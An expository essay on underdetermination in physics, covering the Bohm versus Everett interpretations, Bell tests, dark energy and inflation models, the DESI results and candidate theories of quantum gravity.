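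These experiments tested Diósi's equations for the jostling. Penrose proposed only the formula for τ, which predicts no radiation, so physicists can keep the formula and change the equations. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) does this with a model that has no universal jostling and therefore predicts no X-rays. An interference experiment with masses approaching the Planck mass, about 22 micrograms, could test this model. The failed prediction did not show which part of the theory was wrong, which is Duhem's problem again.

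### Three arguments about equivalent theories

In the *Nature* survey, 58% of respondents thought that experiments would help decide between interpretations. That is reasonable for collapse theories but much less so for Bohm's and Everett's theories, which are a good test of philosophers' claims about equivalence.

Van Fraassen holds that science aims only for theories whose claims about observable things are true. On this view, a physicist can trust the predictions of quantum mechanics without believing in hidden particles or other worlds. Critics reply that this caution would also undermine trust in the predictions, because another theory could fit every observation so far but predict different future ones. Van Fraassen answers that people have to take this risk to use a theory, but believing in its unobservable parts adds an unnecessary risk.

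According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would rather believe as much as the evidence supports. Philip Kitcher, for example, asks doubters to produce a serious rival before expecting anyone to lose confidence in a theory. That is a good answer when the rival is only a possibility, but Bohm and Everett have produced serious rivals, so van Fraassen's advice is more persuasive here than usual. Still, physicists who follow it and ignore the unobservable parts of a theory may miss what those parts imply, and John Bell found his theorem by thinking about the particles in Bohm's theory.

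Laudan and Leplin argue that two theories can stop being empirically equivalent, because equivalence depends on current instruments and background assumptions, and both change. Better instruments alone would not distinguish Bohm's theory from Everett's, since the proof of their equivalence covers any instrument that obeys the same quantum mechanics, but a change in assumptions might. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that particles in the early universe were not yet distributed according to |ψ|². If some of them still aren't, they would violate the Born rule in a way that Bohm's theory allows and Everett's does not, but nobody has found any such particles.

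The proof also gives a reason to doubt a July 2025 claim by physicists that the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier did not fit Bohm's theory. If ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the recorded data, Bohm's theory should predict them too. The conflict therefore more likely comes from how the experimenters worked out the speed.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that equivalent theories can receive different support from the rest of science. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022), the philosopher David Wallace goes further and denies that Bohm's and Everett's theories are equivalent. He points out that physicists built Bohm's theory for a fixed number of slow particles, but explaining the blue of the sky or the magnetism of the muon takes quantum field theory. In quantum field theory, a particle's mass and charge depend on the energy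 of the process, and at some energies even the kind of particle changes, from protons and neutrons to quarks and gluons. Bohm's theory needs something that has an exact value at all times and also determines where a measuring device's pointer is. Wallace knows of nothing in quantum field theory that meets both requirements, and he finds the same difficulty in collapse theories.

Some of Bohm's followers say that their theory already reproduces the predictions of quantum field theory. Wallace challenges them to calculate one of those predictions, such as how often electrons and positrons scatter off each other, and to carry the calculation through to the reading on an instrument. Nobody had done so by 2022. Wallace is a leading defender of Everett's interpretation, but the challenge does not depend on that interpretation being right. It also requires no new data, so a better reasoner could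 either meet it or prove that nobody can.

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that a short proof that two theories are observationally equivalent is possible only if they have very similar structures. Anything that only one of them contains makes no observable difference and may not be real. Norton takes no side on Bohm's theory, but it seems to fit this description, because it contains Everett's whole wavefunction and adds particles. Some of Everett's followers call it "Everett in denial", since the guiding wave still contains all the other branches, with observers in them.

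Bohm and Everett disagree about whether a measurement has one outcome or many, so their theories differ in more than wording. Both theories include the wavefunction, and Bohm's adds particles. Removing the particles would leave Everett's theory and settle the dispute in his favor, so it would need its own argument. *The Information-Theoretic View of Quantum Mechanics and the Measurement Problem(s)* (2022) makes a related objection to the philosopher Jeffrey Bub, who compares Bohm's particles to Lorentz's ether. The comparison is based only on whether a theory makes new predictions and ignores other differences between the two cases. For example, physics had no further use for the ether, while Bohm's particles explain why we see one outcome.

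*The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) suggests two conditions for treating rival theories as one when one contains something the other lacks. Future instruments must be unlikely to detect the extra part, and it must not help scientists develop the theory. By 1905 the ether's state of rest met both conditions. Bohm's particles may meet the first, but they arguably fail the second because of what Bell learned from them.

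### What better reasoning could add

More reasoning could help by finding mistakes in proofs. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables, such as Bohm's particle positions, could reproduce quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that it relied on an unjustified assumption, but few physicists noticed. Many still believed the proof when Bohm published a counterexample in 1952.

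Another would be to derive the Born rule from Everett's theory. Suppose the pointer's left and right positions have amplitudes √(1/3) and √(2/3). Counting branches would give each a probability of one half, but the Born rule gives one third and two thirds. The physicist Wojciech Zurek's argument starts by letting the surroundings divide the right-hand branch into two equal parts:

√(2/3)|right⟩ → √(1/3)|right, 1⟩ + √(1/3)|right, 2⟩

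There are now three branches with equal amplitudes. Zurek argues from symmetry that each has a probability of one third, so the right-hand position has a probability of two thirds. Critics reply that his argument assumes that branches have probabilities and that the probabilities depend only on amplitudes. If nobody can justify those assumptions, Everett's theory makes no statistical predictions and is not equivalent to Bohm's. Bohm's followers also still have to explain why the particles' initial positions were distributed according to |ψ|².

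Better reasoning could also show how well each theory fits relativity. In Bohm's theory, the velocity of one particle can depend on where distant particles are at the same instant. Relativity has no universal "same instant", so Bohm's theory needs a preferred state of rest, which experiments can't detect if the particles' positions are distributed according to |ψ|². Everett's theory doesn't need one. Needing a preferred state of rest would count heavily against Bohm's theory if some other theory of hidden variables could avoid the problem, and Bell wondered whether any could.

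### Bell's inequality

Physicists had been arguing about hidden variables since at least 1935, when Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described pairs of particles now called entangled. In a later version of their example, two electrons always give opposite results when experimenters measure their spins along the same direction, however far apart the electrons are. Einstein thought the electrons must carry their results from the start, because otherwise measuring one would instantly affect the other. Niels Bohr disagreed, but both men accepted the predictions of quantum mechanics, so the dispute seemed untestable. In 1954 Wolfgang Pauli compared it to asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

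In 1964 Bell proved that no local theory of hidden variables can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. In a local theory, what happens at one place can't affect another faster than light. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) published the version of the theorem most used in experiments.

Two distant stations, A and B, each receive one particle from a pair. Each station chooses at random between two settings, 0 and 1, and records a result of +1 or −1. If the theory is local, A's result can depend on A's setting and on whatever the particles carry, but not on B's setting. Each pair therefore carries four definite numbers: x₀ and x₁, the results A would get with each setting, and y₀ and y₁, the same for B. If chance also affects a result, one can include it in what the pair carries. Now consider

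s = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁)

Since y₀ and y₁ are each +1 or −1, they are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, y₀ − y₁ is zero and y₀ + y₁ is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, y₀ + y₁ is zero and y₀ − y₁ is 2 or −2. Either way, s is 2 or −2.

The average of s over many pairs therefore lies between −2 and 2. Nobody can measure all four numbers for one pair, but each pair provides one of the four products. If the choice of settings is independent of what the particles carry, the average of each product over the pairs that happened to get those settings will match its average over all pairs. Writing E(a, b) for the average product with settings a and b,

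S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1) ≤ 2

For entangled electrons, quantum mechanics predicts an average product of −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. If A measures at 0° or 90° and B at −135° or 135°, the first three averages are each 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2, so S = 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

Boris Tsirelson later proved that quantum mechanics allows no higher value. In quantum mechanics, operators take the place of the numbers x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁. The order of multiplication can matter for operators, and squaring the sum gives

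S² = 4 − (x₀x₁ − x₁x₀)(y₀y₁ − y₁y₀)

For ordinary numbers both brackets are zero, so S² is 4 and the limit on S is 2. For operators, each bracket can have a size of up to 2, so S² can reach 8 and S can reach 2√2.

The derivation uses only algebra known in 1935, so a better reasoner could have found it almost thirty years earlier. But the derivation could not show whether the real value exceeds 2, because quantum mechanics might have failed for distant particles. In 1972, Stuart Freedman and Clauser obtained a result that agreed with quantum mechanics, but soon afterwards Holt and Francis Pipkin obtained one that agreed with local theories. Only further experiments showed that Holt and Pipkin's result was wrong.

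### The first test without loopholes

For decades, every Bell test had a loophole that let local theories explain its results. If the measuring stations were too close together, a signal could have carried one station's setting to the other in time to affect the result there. If the detectors missed many particles, those they caught might have been unrepresentative. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experiment to close both loopholes at once.

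The team used one electron in each of two diamonds, held at stations 1,280 metres apart on a university campus in Delft, the Netherlands. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Each station chose its setting and finished its measurement in just under 4.2 microseconds, too quickly for a signal to arrive from the other. To entangle the electrons, the team made each emit a photon towards a third station between them. When the two photons arrived there in the right pattern, the electrons were entangled and the attempt counted as a trial. This happened in about six of every billion attempts, or a few times an hour. Every trial produced a result at both stations, so no particles went missing.

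After 220 hours the team had 245 trials, with S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Any local theory would have at most a 3.9% probability of producing a violation this large. Based on earlier checks of the equipment, the team had expected quantum mechanics to give 2.30 ± 0.07. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measurement favors that prediction over a local theory with S = 2 by only about 7 to 1. But *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) notes that two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later. Those experiments used far more pairs, so the probability that chance explained their results was negligible.

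These tests ruled out the kind of theory Einstein had hoped for, but they can't decide between Bohm's theory and Everett's, because both predict the quantum value. They can do so because Bohm's theory is not local and Everett's lacks the single measurement results that the derivation assumes. The tests also change the argument about relativity, since every theory with single results now has to explain a connection between distant events. Bohm's theory needs a preferred state of rest, but this counts less against it than it would have if a local theory had survived.

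A local theory can still fit the results of Bell tests if it denies that the measurement settings are independent of the properties the particles carry. In 2018 physicists chose the settings using light from distant quasars, so any common cause would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago, but a defender of such a theory can always place the cause earlier. Most physicists reject these theories on prior odds, because they require exactly the right coincidences in every experiment.

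## Dark energy and inflation: many theories, few observable numbers

Bohm's and Everett's theories make the same predictions for every measurement. Theories of dark energy and inflation do make different predictions, but many of the differences are too small for any telescope to detect. Cosmologists also have few quantities to measure, because they can observe only one universe, from one place, and can't rerun it under different conditions.

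Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Two teams of astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998 by measuring the distances to exploding stars, or supernovae. The simplest explanation is Einstein's cosmological constant, Λ, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of empty space. On this view, dark energy makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, combines Λ with cold dark matter, an unseen and slow-moving kind of matter.

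Inflation is a much earlier burst of accelerating expansion, in the first tiny fraction of a second. It would explain why space is so nearly flat and why the universe looks almost the same in every direction. It would also have stretched microscopic quantum fluctuations to astronomical size, producing the slight unevenness from which galaxies grew.

### Two numbers for each theory

Physicists usually explain inflation, and dark energy if it changes, with a scalar field φ, which has a single value at each point in space. The field has an energy density V(φ), called its potential, and obeys

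φ̈ + 3Hφ̇ + V′(φ) = 0

where each dot is a rate of change, H is the expansion rate of the universe and V′ is the slope of the potential. A ball rolling down a hill against friction obeys the same kind of equation. Here the shape of the hill is V, and the expansion provides the friction.

When such a field acts as dark energy, physicists call it quintessence. Its effect on the expansion depends on w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density:

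w = (½φ̇² − V) / (½φ̇² + V)

A field at rest has w = −1, exactly like Λ, and its density stays constant as space expands. A rolling field has w above −1, and its density falls. Cosmologists summarize the whole history with a straight line,

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The number w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how much it has changed. For Λ, w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

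The two main numbers for inflation describe the fluctuations it left behind. The spectral index, n_s, describes how their strength depends on their size, and would be exactly 1 if they were equally strong at every size. Ferreira and colleagues give the measured value as 0.9649 ± 0.0042. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r = A_t/A_s, compares the strength of gravitational waves from inflation, A_t, with that of the density fluctuations, A_s. Nobody has detected these waves. For a slowly rolling field, in units where the Planck mass is 1,

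r = 8 (V′/V)²

n_s − 1 = 2V″/V − 3 (V′/V)²

where V″ is the curvature of the potential. Measuring both numbers would therefore reveal the slope and curvature of the hill at roughly the place where the field was when the observed fluctuations formed. It would reveal little about the rest of the hill.

### Different hills with the same top

Quintessence theories differ from one another in their potentials, and theorists have proposed a great many. Wolf and Ferreira (2023), in *Underdetermination of dark energy*, argued that measurements of w₀ and wₐ are unlikely ever to single one out. Near any point, a smooth potential equals a Taylor series,

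V(φ) = V₀ + V′φ + ½V″φ² + …

in which the later terms matter only once the field has moved some distance. Dark energy has dominated the universe only recently, and w has stayed close to −1, so the field has not rolled far. At the top of a hill the slope is zero, which leaves

V(φ) ≈ V₀ − ½m²φ²

where m² is the size of the curvature. At the bottom of a valley the sign is plus. An exponential potential has neither a top nor a bottom, but measuring φ from a different starting point turns its first three terms into the plus-sign form.

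One hill-shaped potential comes from particle physics. When an approximate symmetry breaks, it produces a pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone field with the potential V₀[1 + cos(φ/f)], where f sets the width of the hill. The simplest hilltop model uses a parabola instead. With the same height and curvature at the top, the parabola is V₀[2 − φ²/(2f²)].

| Distance rolled, φ/f | Pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone potential, in units of V₀ | Hilltop potential, in units of V₀ |
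|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.878 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −2.5 |

If the field has rolled no further than 0.5, the potentials have never differed by more than 0.2%. A theorist can make the difference as small as they like by assuming a wider hill. But the two theories imply different futures. The hilltop potential eventually becomes negative, which stops the expansion and makes the universe collapse. The pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone field settles into a valley where its potential is zero, and the acceleration ends.

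Cosmologists had expected simple theories of this kind to occupy only a thin strip of values of w₀ and wₐ, so that a measurement outside it would point to more exotic physics. Wolf and Ferreira solved the equations numerically for a universe containing matter and dark energy. With the plus sign, the theories lie on a thin strip where wₐ is about −1.5 times (1 + w₀). With the minus sign, that factor can be anything from about −1.5 to −10, depending on m and the field's starting point. Many different potentials have the minus-sign form near their maximum, so they can all reach the same wide region.

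Those figures use the value and rate of change of w today, but astronomers fit the straight line to observations covering billions of years. When Wolf and Ferreira simulated such a survey, the range shrank to between −1.5 and −2.5, because a hilltop field does most of its rolling very late and a straight line misses the sudden change. The two-number summary therefore discards some of the information in the observations. Wolf and Ferreira suggest fitting V₀ and V″ to the data directly, which might recover part of that information but would still not distinguish between potentials with the same V₀ and V″.

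### How theorists made the problem worse

Cosmologists once hoped that measuring r would narrow down the theories of inflation, and it did eliminate some. The simple potential V = ½m²φ² predicts n_s = 1 − 2/N and r = 8/N, where N, usually about 60, measures how much inflation was still to come when the observed fluctuations formed. That gives n_s = 0.967, which fits the data very well, and r = 0.13. In 2021 the BICEP and Keck telescopes at the South Pole put r below 0.036, which ruled out this potential.

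The formulas for r and n_s also show how other theories can still fit the data. Flattening the hill can make r arbitrarily small, and a curvature of V″/V = −0.018 alone then gives the observed n_s. But inflation also has to end, and on a very flat parabola the slope grows too slowly to end it on time. The hill's Taylor series can have higher-order terms that steepen the slope later. Theorists often neglected these terms when calculating predictions.

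In *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, Wolf and Read review work on the range of predictions that theories of inflation can make. Nina Stein and William Kinney, and later Wolf, found hilltop theories that fit the observed n_s with r as small as desired. Renata Kallosh and colleagues showed that two other families of theories can cover all the values of n_s and r that observations still allow. Tomás Sousa and colleagues used machine learning to search for potentials and found several largely unexplored ones with r too small for experiments to detect. Some of the predicted values of r are many orders of magnitude below the sensitivity of planned experiments, and the theories are not especially complicated.

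Ferreira and colleagues report that a standard catalogue of inflation theories listed 118 in 2014 and 283 in a recent update. Many still fit the data. More capable theorists, or machines, would probably add to the list, since new theories of inflation are easy to produce. Such theorizing is still useful, because it shows that a failure to detect gravitational waves would not refute inflation, though some cosmologists had assumed it might.

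A detection would help much more, because it would eliminate every theory that predicts a much smaller r, though several families of theories could still match the measured value. If r is tiny, experiments can only keep lowering its upper limit, as they do with the mass of Proca's photon. Ferreira and colleagues expect the limit to improve by just over a factor of ten, because microwaves from our galaxy eventually hide the signal.

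### The limit set by having one sky

Theories of inflation predict only the statistics of the fluctuations, not where a particular hot or cold spot should appear. To test these theories, cosmologists separate the map of the cosmic microwave background, the relic radiation from the early universe, into patterns of different angular size. They label each size by a multipole number l, with features roughly 180/l degrees across. At each l, the map contains 2l + 1 independent numbers, and a theory predicts the average of their squares.

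Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance C. Each square then has an average of C and a standard deviation of √2 C. Averaging 2l + 1 of them leaves a fractional uncertainty of

√(2 / (2l + 1))

This is called cosmic variance. At l = 2 there are only five numbers, so the uncertainty is 63%. It falls to 31% at l = 10 and 3% at l = 1,000. A perfect telescope would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the size of the sample. Only observers billions of light-years away, or billions of years in the future, would see a substantially different part of the early universe.

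Cosmic variance matters little for n_s, since the patterns up to l = 2,000 contain about four million independent numbers. It matters more for gravitational waves from inflation, because their clearest mark on the radiation's polarization is at l below about 100, where there are only about 10,000 independent numbers. It also limits the search on the largest scales for departures from a normal distribution, which could reveal more complicated kinds of inflation.

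Other facts about the universe as a whole are even harder to establish by observation. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, explains theorems by the philosopher John Manchak about an observer who knows the exact geometry of everything in their past. In almost every universe that general relativity allows, this observer could not rule out being in a different one. Manchak builds the alternative universe by joining together copies of patches from the observer's own. It obeys the same local laws but need not, for example, look the same in all directions from every point. Most people would consider such a universe contrived, but that is a judgment about prior odds.

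### Whether dark energy is changing

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, offers the best chance of progress on dark energy. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Comparing the apparent size of this distance at different times shows how the universe has expanded. In March 2025 the DESI team published measurements based on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with data on the cosmic microwave background and supernovae, these measurements favored changing dark energy over a cosmological constant (Λ) by as much as 4.2 standard deviations.

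Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, explain that ΛCDM fits each kind of data well on its own, but the fits give different values for the amount of matter in the universe. DESI's distances are about 2% shorter than ΛCDM predicts from the microwave background, while nearby supernovae are about 2% further away than it predicts. The evidence that dark energy changes over time therefore depends on combining measurements. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI's data alone, a 1.6σ preference with supernovae added, and a 2.8σ preference with the microwave background added instead.

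Three teams had compiled separate samples of supernovae, which at first gave quite different answers. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of re-analyzing them.

| Supernova sample, with DESI and the microwave background | First result | After re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

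For the Dark Energy Survey, researchers improved the calibration between telescopes and replaced an approximate formula for the effect of dust with the exact one. For the other two samples, they mainly corrected the estimated masses of the galaxies in which the stars exploded. Most of the change came from better analysis of light that telescopes had already recorded. Camilleri and colleagues then combined the Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey samples into one set of 2,884 supernovae and obtained 3.3σ.

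The Dark Energy Survey supernovae show how sensitive the result is. The evidence for changing dark energy from these supernovae alone moved by less than 0.2σ, but the combined figure fell by 1σ. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of new data from the South Pole Telescope, found less than 3σ evidence with two of the three samples.

Even a 3.2σ result favors changing dark energy over Λ by only about 5 to 1, according to the analysis that Lahav and Shah cite. By the usual calculation for two adjustable numbers, the best values of w₀ and wₐ make the data about 730 times more probable than Λ does. The odds are much lower because the theory also allows many other values, and vague predictions count against it. Someone who initially thought Λ ten times more probable should still prefer it by 2 to 1. Lahav and Shah estimate that a 5σ result would probably mean odds of better than 1,000 to 1 in favor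 of change.

Neutrino masses provide some further support for the idea that dark energy changes. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts, but the latest cosmological data, interpreted with ΛCDM, imply a total below 0.048. Allowing dark energy to change raises that limit to 0.129.

On the other side, fits that assume a constant w give −0.97 ± 0.02, and it would be a coincidence for a changing quantity to average so close to −1. The apparent change in w could also come from an error elsewhere. Gas ionized by the first stars scattered some of the microwave background, and the estimated amount of matter depends on the strength of this scattering, called the optical depth. The Planck satellite's data give values between 0.052 and 0.063. A value above 0.07 would make ΛCDM the better theory, and estimates that leave out Planck's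 largest-scale data give 0.078 ± 0.013.

Experts still disagree about DESI's result. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is very convinced by it, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. DESI has already recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, so its next results should have smaller statistical errors, but they will not by themselves remove errors in the supernova or microwave data.

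If the evidence becomes conclusive, it will rule out Λ and might also rule out simple quintessence. One of the fits that Lahav and Shah list has w₀ = −0.80 and wₐ = −0.72. In this fit, the straight line for w is below −1 until about four billion years ago, so the density of dark energy rises to about 9% above today's value before falling. A quintessence field can't do this, because its formula for w never gives less than −1 when the energy density is positive.

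The straight line may be misleading, however, because Wolf and Ferreira's fits to hilltop fields also drop below −1 in the past, although the fields themselves never do. More important, wₐ in this fit is about −3.7 times (1 + w₀), steeper than the −2.5 that hilltop fields could reach. With the present errors, that is only a hint, but if it holds up, theorists will need something more complicated, such as a field that interacts with gravity or dark matter in a new way.

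The data might instead move back towards Λ, but quintessence would survive, since a field on a flat enough hill hardly rolls. Either way, many theories would remain, and they would disagree about the future. Lahav and Shah show that if the straight line continues beyond today, matter will dominate the universe again in about six billion years and the expansion will go on forever. But the line only summarizes the past, and the hilltop and pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone fields could continue very differently.

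### Choosing one theory, combining them or keeping what they share

Wolf and Read consider three responses to permanent underdetermination, one of which is to find a reason to prefer a particular theory. Their best candidate for inflation is the Higgs field, the only fundamental scalar field that experiments have detected. In its ordinary form, the field would have produced fluctuations far larger than those observed. But quantum theory suggests that at high energies it should also interact directly with the curvature of space. With that interaction, the theory fits the observed n_s and predicts an r of up to about 0.01, which planned experiments could detect.

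Detecting r at the predicted value would be strong evidence against more flexible rivals. A family of theories that spreads its predictions for r evenly over ten powers of ten gives any particular tenth of a power only a 1% chance, so a measurement in the right tenth would favor the Higgs field over that family by 100 to 1. The measurement would not do much to distinguish the Higgs field from a closely related theory by Alexei Starobinsky, which predicts nearly the same numbers. The main argument for the Higgs field over Starobinsky's theory would be that physicists already know the field exists, which affects the prior odds.

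Another response is to build a broader theory that contains the rivals. Clifford Cheung and colleagues did this for inflation by writing down every term that the symmetries of the problem allow, each with an adjustable coefficient that can vary with time. Setting most of the coefficients to zero gives the simplest theories of inflation. The broader theory helps physicists work out what experiments might detect. But Wolf and Read do not think it resolves the underdetermination, and they are right, because physicists still have to choose the coefficients, which amounts to choosing between the theories. The broader theory also doesn't cover the end of inflation, when the field that drove it decayed into the particles that now fill the universe.

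The remaining response is to believe only what the rival theories share. This approach relies on effective field theory, which describes physics at reachable energies and summarizes unknown high-energy physics in a few measurable constants. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive decay as particles interacting at a single point, with a strength given by one constant. Physicists later discovered that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the force. For muon decay, the correction to Fermi's theory is roughly the square of the ratio of the muon's mass to the W's, or about two parts in a million. Fermi's constant depends only on the ratio of the W's mass to the strength of its interactions, so physicists could not have learned the mass by measuring the constant, but they could trust the theory at low energies without knowing the mass.

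For dark energy, Wolf and Read propose to treat V₀ ± ½m²φ² in the same way. They acknowledge that this is not quite the standard method, because the limit here comes from how far the field has rolled rather than from energy. The formula is practical because it leads to a simple equation (that of a damped spring when the sign is plus) and lets one analysis of the data cover a whole family of theories. It would also remain usable if physicists found a fatal flaw in one of those theories. An analysis they cite found that DESI's data slightly favor the minus sign, and this conclusion doesn't depend on which potential is correct.

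*Cosmology as Representation* (Profumo, 2026) extends the idea to cosmology in general. Profumo argues that cosmologists securely know only what stays the same in every description that fits the data, and measures the difference between two theories by how easily data could distinguish them. By that measure, the hilltop and pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone theories are almost the same today.

This approach works less well for inflation. The dark energy field has rolled only a short way down its hill, but inflation has ended, so its field rolled all the way down. A few terms of a Taylor series can't describe that whole path. The shared formula also doesn't cover dark energy theories that change the law of gravity. Wolf and Ferreira note that scientists might detect the effects of some of these theories by testing for new forces, or by observing gravitational waves or the growth of galaxy clusters. A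 simple quintessence field would produce no new force, and measuring its effect on the growth of clusters would add little to what we already learn from the expansion.

The shared formula also can't predict whether the universe will collapse. Taken literally, its minus-sign version implies a collapse, but only because it omits the later terms that would prevent one in a pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone universe. Nobody can measure those terms yet because the field has not rolled far enough.

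## Quantum gravity: choosing a theory by consistency

Theories of inflation differ in quantities that telescopes can measure. But physicists have almost no measurements relevant to quantum gravity, so they judge candidate theories mainly by whether the mathematics is consistent.

### Why gravity needs a quantum theory

In general relativity, the shape of space and time is definite everywhere. The theory has no rule for the gravity of a particle that is in a quantum combination of two places.

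The obvious remedy is to treat gravity as physicists already treat light, with particles called gravitons carrying the force. At low energies this works well. But the amplitude for two gravitons to scatter, whose squared size gives the probability, grows with their energy E roughly as

(E/E_P)², where E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

Here G is Newton's constant, and one GeV is a billion electronvolts, about the energy in a proton's mass. Above the Planck energy, E_P, the formula gives probabilities greater than 1. Finer corrections don't help, because each new level of precision adds infinite terms that physicists can cancel only by measuring another constant, so they would need to measure infinitely many. Well below E_P, an effective field theory with the first few constants is enough, but it fails near the center of a black hole and in the first instants of the universe.

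The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches about 10⁴ GeV, or 10⁻¹⁵ of the Planck energy. Effects proportional to the square of that ratio are of order 10⁻³⁰. To reach the Planck energy with the LHC's magnets, a collider would need a ring about 2,500 light-years in circumference.

### The candidates and a few indirect tests

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and one vibration of a loop of string behaves like a graviton. Because strings split and join over a small region rather than at a point, the infinities disappear. Loop quantum gravity starts from general relativity alone and applies quantum rules to the geometry of space. In asymptotic safety, the endless list of constants settles at high energies towards a pattern that a few measurements would determine. Causal set theory builds spacetime from separate points ordered by cause and effect. The physicist Jonathan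 Oppenheim has proposed instead that gravity is not quantum and fluctuates randomly.

None of these approaches is a finished theory of our universe. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) points out that the usual equations of string theory are an approximation for weakly interacting strings and do not determine the full theory. An exact version exists for universes with a negative cosmological constant, but ours appears to have a positive one. In loop quantum gravity, nobody has shown in general that Einstein's equations emerge at large scales.

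Light from distant explosions provides one indirect test of quantum gravity. In some proposals, the speed of light depends slightly on its energy. For a photon of 31 GeV the difference might be a few parts in 10¹⁸, but over billions of years it would add up to a delay of about a second. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded such a photon from a burst more than seven billion light-years away. It arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which ruled out the simplest version of the effect. If the delay depended on the square of the ratio of the photon's energy to the Planck energy, it would be far too short to detect. Neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity firmly predicts a delay, so the result is hardly evidence against either.

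In 2017 two groups proposed a laboratory test of whether gravity alone can entangle two tiny objects, each with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms and each in a superposition of two places. Entanglement would count strongly against Oppenheim's theory. It would not help to choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because any theory that matches the effective field theory at low energies predicts the same entanglement.

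### What consistency has achieved

The best case for reasoning alone is that a theory can satisfy both quantum mechanics and special relativity only with great difficulty. In the 1960s Steven Weinberg showed that a massless particle of spin 2 can interact consistently only if it couples to all matter and energy with equal strength. Together with later work, this result makes general relativity the only low-energy theory of such a particle. But physicists needed observation to determine the spin, because a massless particle of spin 0 leads to a theory like Nordström's, which is just as consistent.

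Physicists also used consistency to work out where to look for the Higgs boson. Without the Higgs, the probability that two W bosons scatter off each other would exceed 1 at a little over 1,000 GeV. Something had to prevent this at energies within the LHC's reach, though the argument did not show that it had to be a Higgs boson. In 2012 the collider's experiments found the Higgs at 125 GeV.

In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz found that almost every choice of forces in ten-dimensional string theory makes the quantum theory inconsistent. The main exceptions had the symmetry groups SO(32) and E₈×E₈. Theorists ended up with five string theories, and in the 1990s they found strong evidence that all five are limits of a single theory.

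However, one theory can allow many different sets of predictions. Six of string theory's nine dimensions of space have to curl up too small to see, and by a common estimate they can do so in 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each with different particles and forces. Even if physicists could choose string theory by its consistency, they would still have to find out which of these versions describes our universe.

### Deriving string scattering from general assumptions

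Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, tried to derive string theory's scattering formulas without assuming that strings exist. They considered an amplitude A(s, t) for two particles to scatter into two, where s is the square of the total energy and −t is the square of the momentum they exchange. They made these main assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
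| Lorentz invariance | The laws are the same at any constant velocity |
| Unitarity | Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1 |
| Crossing symmetry | Exchanging s and t leaves the amplitude unchanged |
| Tree level | Interactions are weak enough to ignore the corrections from virtual loops |
| Ultrasoftness | With enough momentum exchanged, the amplitude falls faster than any chosen power of the energy |
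| Minimal zeros | Certain parts of the amplitude vanish only where they have to |

At high energy and fixed t, the amplitude behaves as

A(s, t) ≈ f(t) (−s)^α(t)

where f and α are functions still to be found. The amplitude also becomes infinite at each energy that matches the mass of a particle the collision can form. If n numbers these masses, the strength of each infinity is a polynomial in t called the residue, R(n, t). Cheung and colleagues prove that at large n

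R(n, t) ∝ sin(πα(t))

For negative t, the residue therefore has to vanish whenever α(t) is a negative whole number, apart from some special cases. Ultrasoftness makes α pass through every negative whole number beyond its starting value, so there are infinitely many required zeros. If there are no others, the residue has the form

R(n, t) = c(n) [α(t) + 1] [α(t) + 2] … [α(t) + N]

possibly with repeated factors. Matching this to the way the amplitude grows with energy forces α to be a straight line. The squares of the particle masses are then evenly spaced, and the highest spin rises by one at each step, exactly as for the vibrations of a string. With suitable units, the only amplitude left is

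A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t)

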